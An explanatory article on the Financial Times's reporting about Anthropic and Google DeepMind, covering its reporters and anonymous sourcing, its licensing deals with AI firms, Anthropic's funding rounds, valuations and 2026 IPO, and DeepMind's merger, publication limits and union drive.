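# Financial Times coverage of Anthropic and Google DeepMind

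## What does the Financial Times publish about the two labs, and who writes it?

The Financial Times (FT) is a London-based daily business newspaper. It writes mainly for people in finance, business and government, and most of its articles are behind a paywall. In March 2024 it had more than 1.4 million subscribers, over a million of them digital and about a fifth of them in the United States, according to Nieman Lab's *Don’t expect help from the disruptors* (2024). The Japanese company Nikkei owns the paper outright and publishes no worldwide accounts for it, but Press Gazette, a British journalism trade magazine, has seen internal figures that put its 2024 revenue at £540 million. The FT regulates its own journalism under its Editorial Code of Practice, according to a notice on the website of its consulting arm, FT Strategies.

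Dario Amodei and other former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded the American company Anthropic in 2021. It is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its models are called Claude, and it earns most of its money from businesses, above all through its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic presents itself as more careful than the other leading labs. In the spring of 2026 it gave its model Mythos only to selected partners, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company was still private in early November 2026, but Ehsan (2026) noted in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that it had just amended its filing for a stock market listing in New York.

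Google DeepMind is Google's AI lab and builds the Gemini models. Google formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with its own research group, Google Brain. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, runs it. The lab competes with Anthropic. Anthropic has to raise money repeatedly from outside investors, while DeepMind draws on its parent's profits. Because it is part of a large listed company, DeepMind has no funding rounds or valuations of its own for reporters to uncover. Coverage of the two labs also overlaps because Google invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

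### The reporters and the forms of their work

Madhumita Murgia became the FT's first artificial intelligence editor in February 2023. Tobitt (2023), in *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech*, described the role as lead correspondent on the business, policy and science of AI, based on the technology desk but writing across the paper. Murgia also wrote *Code Dependent*, a book on how AI affects ordinary people in nine countries. SXSW London's undated speaker page, *Madhumita Murgia*, still lists her as AI editor and mentions that the book was shortlisted for a 2024 prize. Cristina Criddle, a former BBC technology reporter, is the FT's AI correspondent in San Francisco, according to HubSpot's *Cristina Criddle*.

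George Hammond is the FT's venture capital correspondent. HumanX's *George Hammond*, written for a conference in April 2026, mentions his particular focus on the AI investment boom. He previously covered property in London and finance in Hong Kong. Clara Murray is a data journalist. Talking Biz News announced that she was joining the paper to work on companies, markets and wider data-led stories, and John Schofield Trust's *Clara Murray (2023) joins the FT* places her in the visual and data journalism team. Neither notice links her to AI in particular.

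Two senior editors also cover the labs. John Thornhill, the innovation editor, writes columns, and Murad Ahmed, the technology news editor, presents the podcast Tech Tonic. Both appear with Criddle in the episode of 6 May 2026, which StationLM's *AI Labs* (2026) reproduces as a transcript. The 27-minute episode opens a season on Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind. Ahmed asks the questions and his colleagues answer from their own reporting, so the episode includes judgements that a news story would normally leave out. Thornhill, for example, argues that Anthropic will come to resemble an ordinary company as it takes on more shareholders and more duties to them.

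Thornhill had recently interviewed Amodei for Lunch with the FT, the paper's series of conversations over a meal. An interview gives a chief executive room to explain himself, but it depends on what he is willing to discuss. Thornhill recalls that Amodei was "very well prepped" and would not make personal criticisms of his rivals. Amodei laughed when Thornhill raised the suspicion that the warnings about Mythos were marketing.

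Other media repeat the Financial Times's scoops more than its other kinds of story. An early scoop, in February 2023, reported Google's stake in Anthropic. Another, in May 2026, disclosed that Hassabis had personally invested in Anthropic in its early days. The paper's slower pieces include a magazine profile and a data analysis based on word counts, both of which bear on Anthropic's safety claims.

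The FT has a separate opinion department. On 16 June 2026 the paper ran "The White House's capricious controls on Anthropic", an editorial, meaning an unsigned article that gives the institution's view. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the company's strongest models. The editorial's summary line, as listed on QOSHE, a site that collects newspaper columns, criticises an "opaque approach" that could hamper AI development. A column published a day later called for a global agreement on how to control the technology. Such an editorial is evidence of the paper's position on policy and should not count as reporting on the lab.

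### What "people familiar with the matter" means

Many of the scoops rely on unnamed sources. The paper usually calls them "people familiar with the matter", and it did so in the story about Hassabis, according to both Particle.news, in *Financial Times: Demis Hassabis Was an Early Anthropic Investor*, and AI Directory. The phrase means that more than one person spoke to the reporter, who knows their identities and believes they were in a position to know, perhaps because they sat in the meetings or saw the documents. The paper also stakes its reputation on the story being right.

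An attribution to unnamed people leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to weigh the claim. The people may be employees, investors, bankers, lawyers or rivals. They may have direct knowledge or may have heard the information from a colleague, and two of them may have heard it from the same colleague. Their motives are also undisclosed, which matters in a story about a funding round because existing shareholders gain from a report that others are eager to buy at a higher price. The information can also be correct on the day and wrong a month later, because negotiations change. The wording therefore matters, since saying a company "is in talks to raise" a sum is a weaker claim than saying it "has raised" it.

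Outsiders can check some reports that rely on unnamed sources. Ehsan's article describes one from the trade magazine Adweek, about a licence between Anthropic and the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency. Adweek cited two people familiar with the matter, and neither company confirmed the deal on the record. But on election night in November 2026, anyone using Claude could see that the chatbot's answers about polling carried a credit to the AP. Outsiders have no similar way to check Hassabis's investment. Even a stock market prospectus names only the largest shareholders, directors and senior executives, so it could omit a small early stake. Several websites repeated the story, but they took it from the FT and so don't independently confirm it.

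### Reading the articles without a subscription

Much of this work reaches non-subscribers through syndication, in which other outlets republish articles under licence. The Irish Times and the technology site Ars Technica both carry FT stories this way, usually with a credit line. The FT's own Chinese-language service prints some articles in the original English. *Anthropic offers Claude chatbot to US lawmakers for $1*, from August 2025, appears there with its headline, standfirst and body text. The body text opens with the company's attempt to win influence in Washington through the offer.

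The Irish Times topic page on Anthropic mixes news, columns and podcasts and does not mark which items come from the FT, so a reader looking for licensed copies of FT articles has to open each item and check the credit. An outlet that buys a story may also shorten it or change the headline, but the wording is otherwise the FT's, so licensed copies are worth finding.

A summary by another outlet is a much poorer substitute. Summaries lose the qualifications first, such as how many people spoke, whether the company declined to comment, and whether a figure was a target or a result. They also blend sources. Particle.news puts the disclosure about Hassabis beside reports of Anthropic's enormous spending on Google's cloud computing, and a reader cannot tell which of those facts the FT found. AI Directory calls Hassabis "the founder" of DeepMind, although he had co-founders.

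Machine-made summaries can also add claims that the speakers didn't make. According to the summary at the top of StationLM's transcript, Anthropic's culture makes up for "lower salaries" than the technology giants pay. In the conversation, Criddle says only that the staff often give part of their pay to charity and that few of them leave. The transcript is far more useful, but it runs the three speakers together without labels and misspells several names, including Amodei's, so quotations need checking against the audio.

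### The paper's own dealings with AI companies

The FT also does business with the companies it covers, and the clearest case is OpenAI. On 29 April 2024 the two announced a partnership and licence, the price of which nobody has published. OpenAI's *We’re bringing the Financial Times’ world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024) describes the agreement and includes statements from both sides. ChatGPT could show its users short summaries and quotations from FT articles, with attribution and links, and OpenAI could use the journalism to improve its models. The two would also develop products for FT readers together. The paper had already bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organisations, for all its employees. Columbia Journalism Review added that the licence allowed OpenAI to train on both free and paywalled articles.

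The paper's link with Anthropic is Ask FT, a chatbot that it began testing in March 2024 with some customers of FT Professional, its subscription service for organisations. When a user types a question, the paper's own search system looks for relevant articles in the archive, and a language model writes an answer from them, with references. Voicebot.ai's *Financial Times Launches Generative AI Chatbot for Subscribers* and Newstex's *The Financial Times transforms archive access with Ask FT*, both trade reports, identify the model as Claude 3, which was then Anthropic's newest.

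The FT's own launch announcement, as quoted in MediaPost's *The 'Financial Times' Unveils Generative AI Tool For Business Subscribers*, referred to "a third-party large language model". *How Ask FT is fulfilling user needs*, a later account by the paper's consulting arm, FT Strategies, names no supplier. The use of Claude at launch is therefore well documented in the trade press but not confirmed by either company, and it is unclear whether Claude still runs the tool.

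That later account wrongly describes the engine as trained only on FT content, with no prior knowledge. A general model from an outside supplier has already been trained on a vast range of other text before it is used with the archive. The FT can restrict the material the model is instructed to answer from, but even that does not guarantee a correct reply. Newstex reported that the early version still listed Nikki Haley as a candidate in the 2024 American presidential election after she had withdrawn. The tool opened to all FT Professional customers in April 2025. Most of its users work in finance, consulting and law.

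The FT's dealings with Google are older and less friendly. Tobitt (2024), in *News organisations are forced to accept Google AI crawlers*, reported that Matt Rogerson, the FT's director of global public policy, argued in November 2024 that Google had broken its "social contract" with publishers. Rogerson's complaint was that Google used to send readers to publishers' sites in return for indexing them, but now put AI-written summaries of their articles in its search results. But on 11 February 2026 Jon Slade, the FT's chief executive since July 2025, announced that Google would license FT journalism for a series of AI pilot projects. Tobitt (2026), in *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*, grouped the agreement with deals thought to involve cash payments. Slade admitted that the paper did not yet know where the pilots would lead, and he did not mention Google DeepMind.

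The FT sells to smaller AI businesses too. *FT parent strikes artificial intelligence deal* (Roush, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the FT's parent group invested in RavenPack, which analyses data for financial firms, and licensed content to it. Digiday's *‘The net is tightening’ on AI scraping* explains that the FT also gives corporate clients access to its articles for use in their private AI systems. In the same interview, Rogerson cited Anthropic as a warning to others because it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion after book authors sued it over pirated copies.

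Anthropic does not appear to have paid the FT for its journalism. According to Ehsan, Anthropic first paid a digital news publisher for a licence in its November 2026 deal with AP. OpenAI, and probably Google, are customers of the FT. The FT is itself a customer of Anthropic if Ask FT still runs on Claude.

Some outlets routinely tell their readers about such connections. The Next Web, a technology site that the FT then owned, named its owner in the first sentence of *OpenAI to train LLMs on Financial Times content* (2024), its report on the April 2024 agreement. By contrast, the three speakers in the Tech Tonic episode on Anthropic compare the company with OpenAI and Google at length without mentioning that the FT has dealings with all three companies. A sentence about this at the start would have let listeners judge for themselves.

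The ties do not show that the coverage is biased. They are with three competitors at once, so it is hard to say whom they would favour, and the episode is critical of Anthropic. Criddle says that the release of Mythos shows a company willing to put out software that may not be entirely safe. Ahmed mentions readers who had commented under the paper's Mythos stories that the FT was part of Anthropic's "marketing arm". They were objecting to how much attention the paper gave the company's warnings, an objection that does not depend on a contract.

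## How did the paper report Anthropic's fundraising and valuation?

On 3 February 2023 the FT reported that Google had invested about $300mn in Anthropic in late 2022 for roughly 10 per cent of the company. Nobody had reported the investment before. Three people familiar with the arrangement told the paper that Anthropic had to spend the money on computing power from Google's cloud division. Anthropic was then small and had not yet released Claude to the public. It had raised a little over $700mn before Google's investment, including $500mn from Alameda Research, the hedge fund of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Alameda had since gone bankrupt.

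Google and Anthropic announced a cloud partnership the same day. Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, quotes Amodei's statement about the partnership but cites the FT for the size of the stake. Paying $300mn for a tenth of the company implies a valuation of $3bn. Mollman also repeats a New York Times estimate of roughly $5bn, at which $300mn would buy only 6 per cent. The two newspapers may have been describing different transactions.

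Amazon and Anthropic themselves announced Amazon's first investment, of up to $4bn, in September 2023 and another $4bn in November 2024. In January 2025, the Financial Times' *Google increases investment in Anthropic by another $1 billion* (2025) reported Google's further investment and discussed it in the context of a competition inquiry. Under Lina Khan, the US Federal Trade Commission had examined Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic, along with Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Khan was about to leave, and dealmakers were growing more confident that they could form such ties.

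The same article put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $1bn in December 2024, about ten times the figure a year earlier. It attributed this to only one person with knowledge of the company's finances, but Anthropic later confirmed that the level was about $1bn at the start of 2025. The FT added that investors did not expect Anthropic or its rivals to make a profit soon, given the cost of developing leading models.

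In July 2025 the paper reported that Amazon was discussing another multibillion-dollar investment in Anthropic. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the story, *Amazon weighing new multibillion-dollar investment in Anthropic* (2025), the paper also reported that Anthropic had capped Amazon's stake below 33 per cent and had similar terms with Google. SiliconANGLE adds that Amazon had already invested about $13.8bn, mostly through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. Amazon had announced only $8bn of investments by then, so the larger number probably reflects a rise in the value of its holding.

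Amazon announced its next commitment to Anthropic in April 2026, nine months after the paper's story about their talks. It was for $5bn, with an option to add up to $20bn more. Anthropic's valuation had risen from $61.5bn in March 2025 to $183bn that September, when it raised $13bn.

The paper's report on a stock market listing held up better. On 2 December 2025 it reported that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It said the IPO could come as early as 2026. LexisNexis' *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026* carries the Reuters version, in which neither Anthropic nor the law firm had responded to requests for comment. Garfinkle (2025), writing in Fortune two days later, cautioned that it was "still early days". Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO on 1 June 2026, and its shares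 began trading on 19 November. The FT had the timing right almost a year ahead, although "as early as" also allowed for a later date.

### The two funding rounds of 2026

The FT reported on the next round in several stories in January 2026. According to Verdict, people with direct knowledge of the discussions told the FT that Anthropic was seeking $25bn or more at a valuation of $350bn. The Singaporean state fund GIC and the American investor Coatue had each committed $1.5bn. Microsoft and Nvidia had pledged up to $15bn between them, and the venture capital firm Sequoia was planning to join even though it already held stakes in OpenAI and xAI. The FT linked Sequoia's decision to a change of leadership, since its previous head, Roelof Botha, had been wary of concentrating money in highly valued start-ups. The FT also warned that the total might change.

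On 27 January the FT reported that the deal was close. PYMNTS's *Anthropic in Late Talks on Funding Round Valued at $350 Billion* gives the new figure as $20bn, double the amount Anthropic had first discussed. The $20bn excluded $15bn from Microsoft and Nvidia, whereas the $25bn in the earlier story combined that $15bn with the original $10bn. One investor told the FT that interest had reached as much as six times what Anthropic originally expected.

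The final amount was $30bn. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* gives the valuation in its headline, while the FT later described the same round as "valuing it at $350bn". Both are correct. A pre-money valuation is what investors judge a company to be worth before their new money goes in, and a post-money valuation adds that money:

pre-money valuation + new investment = post-money valuation

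$350bn + $30bn = $380bn

The same distinction applies to the next round. In late May 2026 the Financial Times' *Anthropic finalises $65bn funding deal to surpass OpenAI's valuation* gave $900bn as the valuation without the new investment and $965bn in the subheading, "including the new money". The difference affects estimates of the investors' stake. At a single share price, $65bn buys about 6.7 per cent of a company worth $965bn after the deal. Dividing by $900bn gives 7.2 per cent, which is too high.

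The distinction also affects the article's first sentence, where the FT wrote that the round would "nearly treble" Anthropic's valuation. Before the new money in each round, the valuation went from $350bn to $900bn, a multiple of 2.6. After it, the valuation went from $380bn to $965bn, a multiple of 2.5. The multiple reaches 2.8 only if February's lower figure is compared with May's higher one. The claim that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI is better supported, because Anthropic's valuation exceeded OpenAI's most recent one of $852bn even before the new money.

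Anthropic's reported valuation rose quickly that spring. Google and Amazon made new commitments in April at a $350bn valuation, while TechCentral.ie carried headlines in the middle of that month that Anthropic was seeking investors at $800bn. According to Quartz's summary, the FT reported in early May that the company was exploring a large fundraising over the summer that could value it at close to $1tn. The reported valuation was about right, but the round closed before the summer began.

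### How close were the advance reports?

The advance figures for both funding rounds were too low. In January the FT expected Anthropic to raise about $20bn, and the company raised $30bn. In May the original target was $30bn, and the total came to $65bn. These comparisons overstate the errors because the figures do not all include the same money.

The January estimate excluded Microsoft and Nvidia, so if any of their $15bn went into the final $30bn, the FT was closer than it appears. The May target of $30bn covered only financial institutions. The FT reported that $15bn of the completed $65bn deal came from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, which had already committed the money. That leaves $50bn to compare with the target, and the FT attributed part of the excess to suppliers of computing infrastructure.

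Amazon supplied $5bn of the hyperscalers' $15bn. The other $10bn matches the upfront payment Google had promised in April as part of a commitment of up to $40bn, with the rest dependent on performance targets. Quartz reports that both companies had agreed to invest at a valuation of $350bn. If those terms still applied in May, the cloud companies paid well under half as much per share as the financial investors, although headline writers treated the investments as one round.

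The paper reported Anthropic's valuation more accurately than the size of its funding rounds. Its January figure of $350bn exactly matched the pre-money valuation in February. Negotiators usually settle the price before deciding how many investors to let in, so a report made during the talks can have the right valuation but an outdated round size. The investor who described sixfold interest may have been exaggerating, but in both rounds demand was at least as strong as the paper's sources had suggested.

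### Run-rate revenue

The FT's article on the May round also reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $47bn. It described run-rate revenue as "a metric favoured by start-ups" that estimates annual revenue from short-term performance. Companies often calculate it by multiplying one month's sales by twelve, in which case $47bn means monthly sales of about $3.9bn. When Anthropic announced the figure, it had not yet earned that much in any year, and it would do so only if sales stayed at that level for twelve months.

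Anthropic's run rate and actual revenue differed widely in 2025. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic Reportedly Reaches Profitability as Claude Wins Over Businesses*, gives a run rate of $9bn at the end of that year. Actual revenue for the whole year was nearly $4.6bn, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Both figures can be correct because sales were rising so steeply that weekly revenue at the end of the year was about twice the year's average.

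| Date | Run-rate revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $1bn | Financial Times |
| May 2025 | $3bn | SiliconANGLE |
| July 2025 | more than $4bn | FT, as summarised by SiliconANGLE |
| August 2025 | more than $5bn | PYMNTS |
| End of 2025 | $9bn | Curry |
| February 2026 | $14bn | Axios |
| May 2026 | more than $47bn | Financial Times |

Later revenue suggests that the May figure was not inflated. A yearly rate of $47bn is $11.75bn a quarter, and PYMNTS found quarterly revenue of $11.5bn in the IPO filing, most likely for the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic had forecast revenue of $10.9bn and an operating profit of $559mn for that quarter. Curry credits these forecasts to the FT, but Fortune (2026) credits the same revenue figure to Bloomberg News, so it is unclear whether the FT reported them first.

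Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is harder because, as the FT has warned, the two companies count revenue differently. Both sell partly through cloud companies that keep a share of what the customer pays. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 as revenue and treats the $20 as a cost. OpenAI has generally recorded only the part it keeps, which here would be $80. The two companies could then report revenues 25 per cent apart on identical sales, so a headline about one overtaking the other may depend on the accounting.

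### Circular deals and fears of a bubble

A circular deal is one in which an investor is also the supplier or customer of the company it funds. The FT's 2023 scoop described a simple one, in which Google gave Anthropic $300mn, Anthropic had to spend it on Google's cloud, and Google's cloud division could then book the money as sales. Google used the same cash to gain a stake in Anthropic and expand its cloud business, though it did provide real computing power in return. The worry is that such sales are weak evidence of demand from other customers, and that if Anthropic failed, Google would lose both an investment and a large customer.

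In April 2026, Google committed up to $40bn to Anthropic, more than a hundred times its first investment. Less than two weeks later, TechCentral.ie reported in a headline that Anthropic had pledged $200bn to Google Cloud.

In its article on the $65bn round, the FT reported that the new investors included Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, the three leading makers of memory chips. Anthropic is an end customer for their hardware. The FT connected the investment with earlier "circular agreements" that Anthropic and OpenAI had made with cloud providers and with chipmakers such as Nvidia, and wrote that such arrangements had "added to concerns about a bubble in the sector".

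That warning takes up two sentences in the second half of the article, and the paper does not attribute the concerns to anyone in particular. It quotes only Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter helped to lead the round, and Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer. Both had an interest in the deal looking good. A quotation from a sceptical investor would have given readers another view to consider.

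The article's account of a separate loan gives better evidence about risk. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging roughly $36bn of debt to buy chips designed by Google and Broadcom. Anthropic would lease the chips, and its payments would repay the lenders. Broadcom had in effect guaranteed its own customer's debt by agreeing to pay the senior lenders, who are first in line for repayment, if Anthropic missed a payment.

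The FT reported that the portion of the loan backed by Broadcom was expected to pay 1.5 to 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, while the portion that relied on Anthropic alone was expected to yield about 8 to 8.5 per cent. If the benchmark were 4 per cent, the guaranteed portion would pay about 5.5 to 5.75 per cent, and lenders would be demanding two to three points more to rely on Anthropic's own promise. Part of that gap compensates them for having lower priority for repayment. Even so, the lenders relying on Anthropic's future payments were noticeably more cautious than the investors buying its shares.

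There is also evidence that the business is not entirely circular. Investors' money cannot by itself explain $11.5bn of revenue in one quarter, since Anthropic earns that revenue from businesses that pay to use Claude. Some of those customers are also investors, but the known sums they spend are small by comparison. For example, PYMNTS cites a January 2026 report that Microsoft was on track to spend around $500mn a year on Anthropic's models. The circularity is mostly in Anthropic's own spending, through very large commitments to companies that also own its shares.

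### The listing, from filing to December 2026

Before the IPO, Anthropic tried to reassure investors about its spending. The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026), published on 14 September, reported gross margins above 80 per cent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. This figure did not subtract two very large expenses, the revenue that Anthropic shares with partners such as Amazon and the cost of training its models. This story and the newspaper's later ones on the listing count as FT coverage only if they are credited to the FT.

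Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, observed that spending at AI companies was outpacing even massive revenue. On the same day Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, reported losses of more than $80bn for the year. Anthropic also had two profitable quarters, but those profits were probably operating profits, which exclude certain accounting charges. For example, when a company has issued convertible notes and its valuation soars, the notes become more expensive to honour, and the company may have to record the increase as a loss even though it has paid out no cash.

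The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reported that investors expected a valuation of $1.5tn to $1.75tn, down from a projection of $2tn in August.

Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported on 10 November that Anthropic had circulated its first pricing details early that month, with a plan to sell 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each, but then told its bankers that the pricing information was inaccurate. The widely repeated total of $69.3bn is roughly what the sale would have raised at $80 a share. At $70 it would have raised about $60.7bn.

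The final terms were higher. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the expected range, according to *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026). This valued the company at $1.5tn, the bottom of the range investors had expected in October but more than 50% above its May valuation. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at $81.3bn, a record, above the $75bn SpaceX had raised in June. At $83 each, that is about 980 million shares, well over 100 million more than in the withdrawn plan.

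The shares have traded erratically since then. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed their first day, 19 November, at just over $97. By 24 November they had fallen below $83. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, blamed rising yields on US government bonds, the company's two classes of shares and its lack of profit. The shares then recovered, touching a record $124.17 on 4 December before dropping to $114.44 within minutes of the market's opening, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). The lower price was still 38 per cent above the IPO price and valued Anthropic at roughly $2tn, about what investors had projected in August.

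## How did the paper report the 2023 merger and portray Demis Hassabis?

Google announced the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind on 20 April 2023. Google Brain belonged to the company's research division, and much of its work ended up in products. AI Business' *Google Moves to Consolidate AI Brainpower* credits the team with TensorFlow, a free software library for machine learning, and with technology behind Google Translate and YouTube's video recommendations. Google's research division also developed the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and its competitors. DeepMind was better known for scientific feats. Its program AlphaGo taught itself to play the board game Go better than any human, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Alba and Love (2023) reported for Bloomberg, in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, that people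 inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in Google's products.

Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab. In a memo to staff, which Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day, he named Eli Collins as vice-president of product and put Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind researcher, in charge of a new scientific board. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became chief scientist of both the new lab and Google's research division. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said Dean would head the most critical technical projects, according to The Next Web. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that Dean would leave management and no longer oversee large teams.

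Both executives promised speed and care. TipRanks quotes Pichai as saying the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis told staff that building general AI safely meant solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering problems of the time, so the lab needed "greater speed", closer collaboration and simpler decision-making. Neither explained how moving faster would make the work safer. The memo assigned people to product and research but nobody to safety, although Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who led its safety research, was to help choose the scientific board.

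Reporters elsewhere treated the merger mainly as a competitive move. Alba and Love's Bloomberg report opened by describing it as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. They also noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already moved DeepMind out of its "Other Bets", the ventures with less immediate impact, and into corporate costs. Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* suggested that the merger might end DeepMind's status as an independent unit. The Bloomberg report said little about safety, but its last paragraph cited workers who said Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

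The FT's account of the merger is hard to access without a subscription. Google announced the merger publicly, so other outlets had no reason to credit the FT, as they do when it breaks a story. There is generally less free material on the FT's coverage of DeepMind than on its coverage of Anthropic, and most of it is interviews and other outlets' summaries. It also includes a long essay on the AI race that the FT published a week before the merger.

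### Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI"

The FT published Ian Hogarth's essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) on 13 April. Hogarth invested in AI start-ups and co-wrote the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field. Longreads (2023), a site that recommends long articles, praised the essay's "frank and unexpectedly personal perspective". The website Today in the Markets reposted the full text.

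Hogarth began with a dinner in London where an AI researcher told him that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "possible from now onwards". AGI usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. Hogarth used "God-like AI" for something stronger, a superintelligent computer that develops by itself and can transform the world around it. He argued that the leading companies were openly trying to build such a system without knowing how to do it safely. Many of the people involved had admitted to him privately that they had no way to slow down together, and he believed they would welcome government intervention.

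He called Hassabis "a remarkable person" but wrote that DeepMind had "fired the starting gun" on the race. His main evidence about the lab's priorities was the share of its staff working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put that share at 2 per cent in 2021, compared with about 7 per cent at OpenAI. Later in the essay he put Anthropic's share at 42 per cent.

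That comparison flatters Anthropic, in which Hogarth disclosed that he owned shares. The line above the essay identified him as an investor, and he wrote that he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014, including Anthropic and the defence company Helsing. Near the end he called himself "a small shareholder in Anthropic" and said he could no longer invest in companies that added to the race. He didn't say that he would sell his existing shares. The percentages can also mislead, because Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and 42 per cent of a new company may be very few people. Hogarth himself counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across all the leading labs.

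His conclusions did not favour his investments. He wrote that Anthropic was "locked in the same race" as its rivals, and he wanted governments to turn such companies into something like Cern, the European physics laboratory that many states run jointly. Under a scheme he called "the Island", only researchers at one highly secure site could work on God-like AI, and nobody could sell it until they had proved it safe.

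Hogarth also urged the major labs to co-ordinate more closely "or even merge their efforts". Google's merger a week later joined two groups that already had the same owner and was meant to speed up their work, so it was hardly the kind he meant. The essay is an outside contributor's argument, so it shows what the FT thought worth printing at length, not what its reporters had found out about DeepMind.

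### Holding back research

Two years after the merger, the FT had evidence of how DeepMind's closer tie to Google's products affected its scientists. On 1 April 2025 it reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, says the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. The FT's sources said the aim was to protect Google's competitive position.

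The sourcing was broader than for many of the paper's funding scoops. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the sources included seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Former staff may hold grudges, but some of the seven still worked there, and researchers who submit papers know the rules first-hand.

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind researchers could not publish papers that revealed secrets about Gemini. The commercial motive is clear, since OpenAI had used the transformer, which Google published, to build ChatGPT, and Google then had to catch up. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the lab had also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If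 that is right, the published papers make Gemini look better than it is, and users of both companies' products may learn about flaws late or not at all.

Other AI companies also became more secretive, as DeepMind had. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies across the industry withholding research they might once have shared, and counted this among the things slowing progress.

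Fortune (2026) brought up the FT's story again in August 2026, when it reported figures from the research firm Zeki on researchers and advanced engineers. By then, DeepMind was hiring about two of them for every one who left, down from roughly 12. A quarter of those who had left in the past year had gone to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers noted that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, which may have made the lab less attractive to scientists. DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

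The timing fits, but there are other explanations. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), also in Fortune, DeepMind employees talked about exhaustion, frustration at being behind in the race, and the chance to get shares in a rival before it went public. Anthropic was then preparing its stock market listing and, unlike DeepMind, could offer such shares.

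### The London staff and defence contracts

On 26 April 2025 the FT reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). They objected to Google's sale of AI technology to defence groups with ties to the Israeli government. Reuters' *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025) attributes the figure to people familiar with the matter and adds that Google, DeepMind and the union did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

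The summaries emphasise different parts of the story. The Jewish Chronicle's headline, *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel* (2025), focused on the Israeli contracts. Tech Monitor wrote that the organisers were campaigning more broadly on transparency, workplace rights and ethical oversight. NDTV's *Google DeepMind UK Workers To Unionise Over AI Sales* mentioned pressure from Google to find commercial uses for the lab's AI, which connects the dispute with the paper's report on publication rules earlier that month.

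Another grievance was that in February 2025 Google had removed from its published principles a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the promise in 2018 after employees revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone operations.

The union drive proved real and continued into 2026. In April, Google agreed to let the US defence department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The following month, the CWU and another union, Unite, formally asked the company to recognise them. Fortune (2026) reported that recognition would cover around 1,000 staff tied to the London office, and that the workers wanted the old promise restored and independent ethics oversight.

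*Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, an AFP report published by Morningstar, quotes DeepMind's cautious first reply. A spokesperson confirmed the letter but said that "there has been no vote to unionise" and that the lab valued "constructive dialogue with employees". On 20 May DeepMind turned down voluntary recognition. It offered instead to negotiate through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). In August a Google spokesperson told Nolan that the process was still at an early stage and that the company would negotiate in good faith.

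### Interviews with Hassabis

The Financial Times asked Hassabis about military uses of AI long before the union drive. In early 2015 Murad Ahmed, then the paper's European technology correspondent, interviewed him at a Cantonese restaurant for *Lunch with the FT*. Before they had ordered, Ahmed, who now presents Tech Tonic, opened by asking whether Hassabis's work would lead to human extinction. The Greek financial site Euro2day carries the English text.

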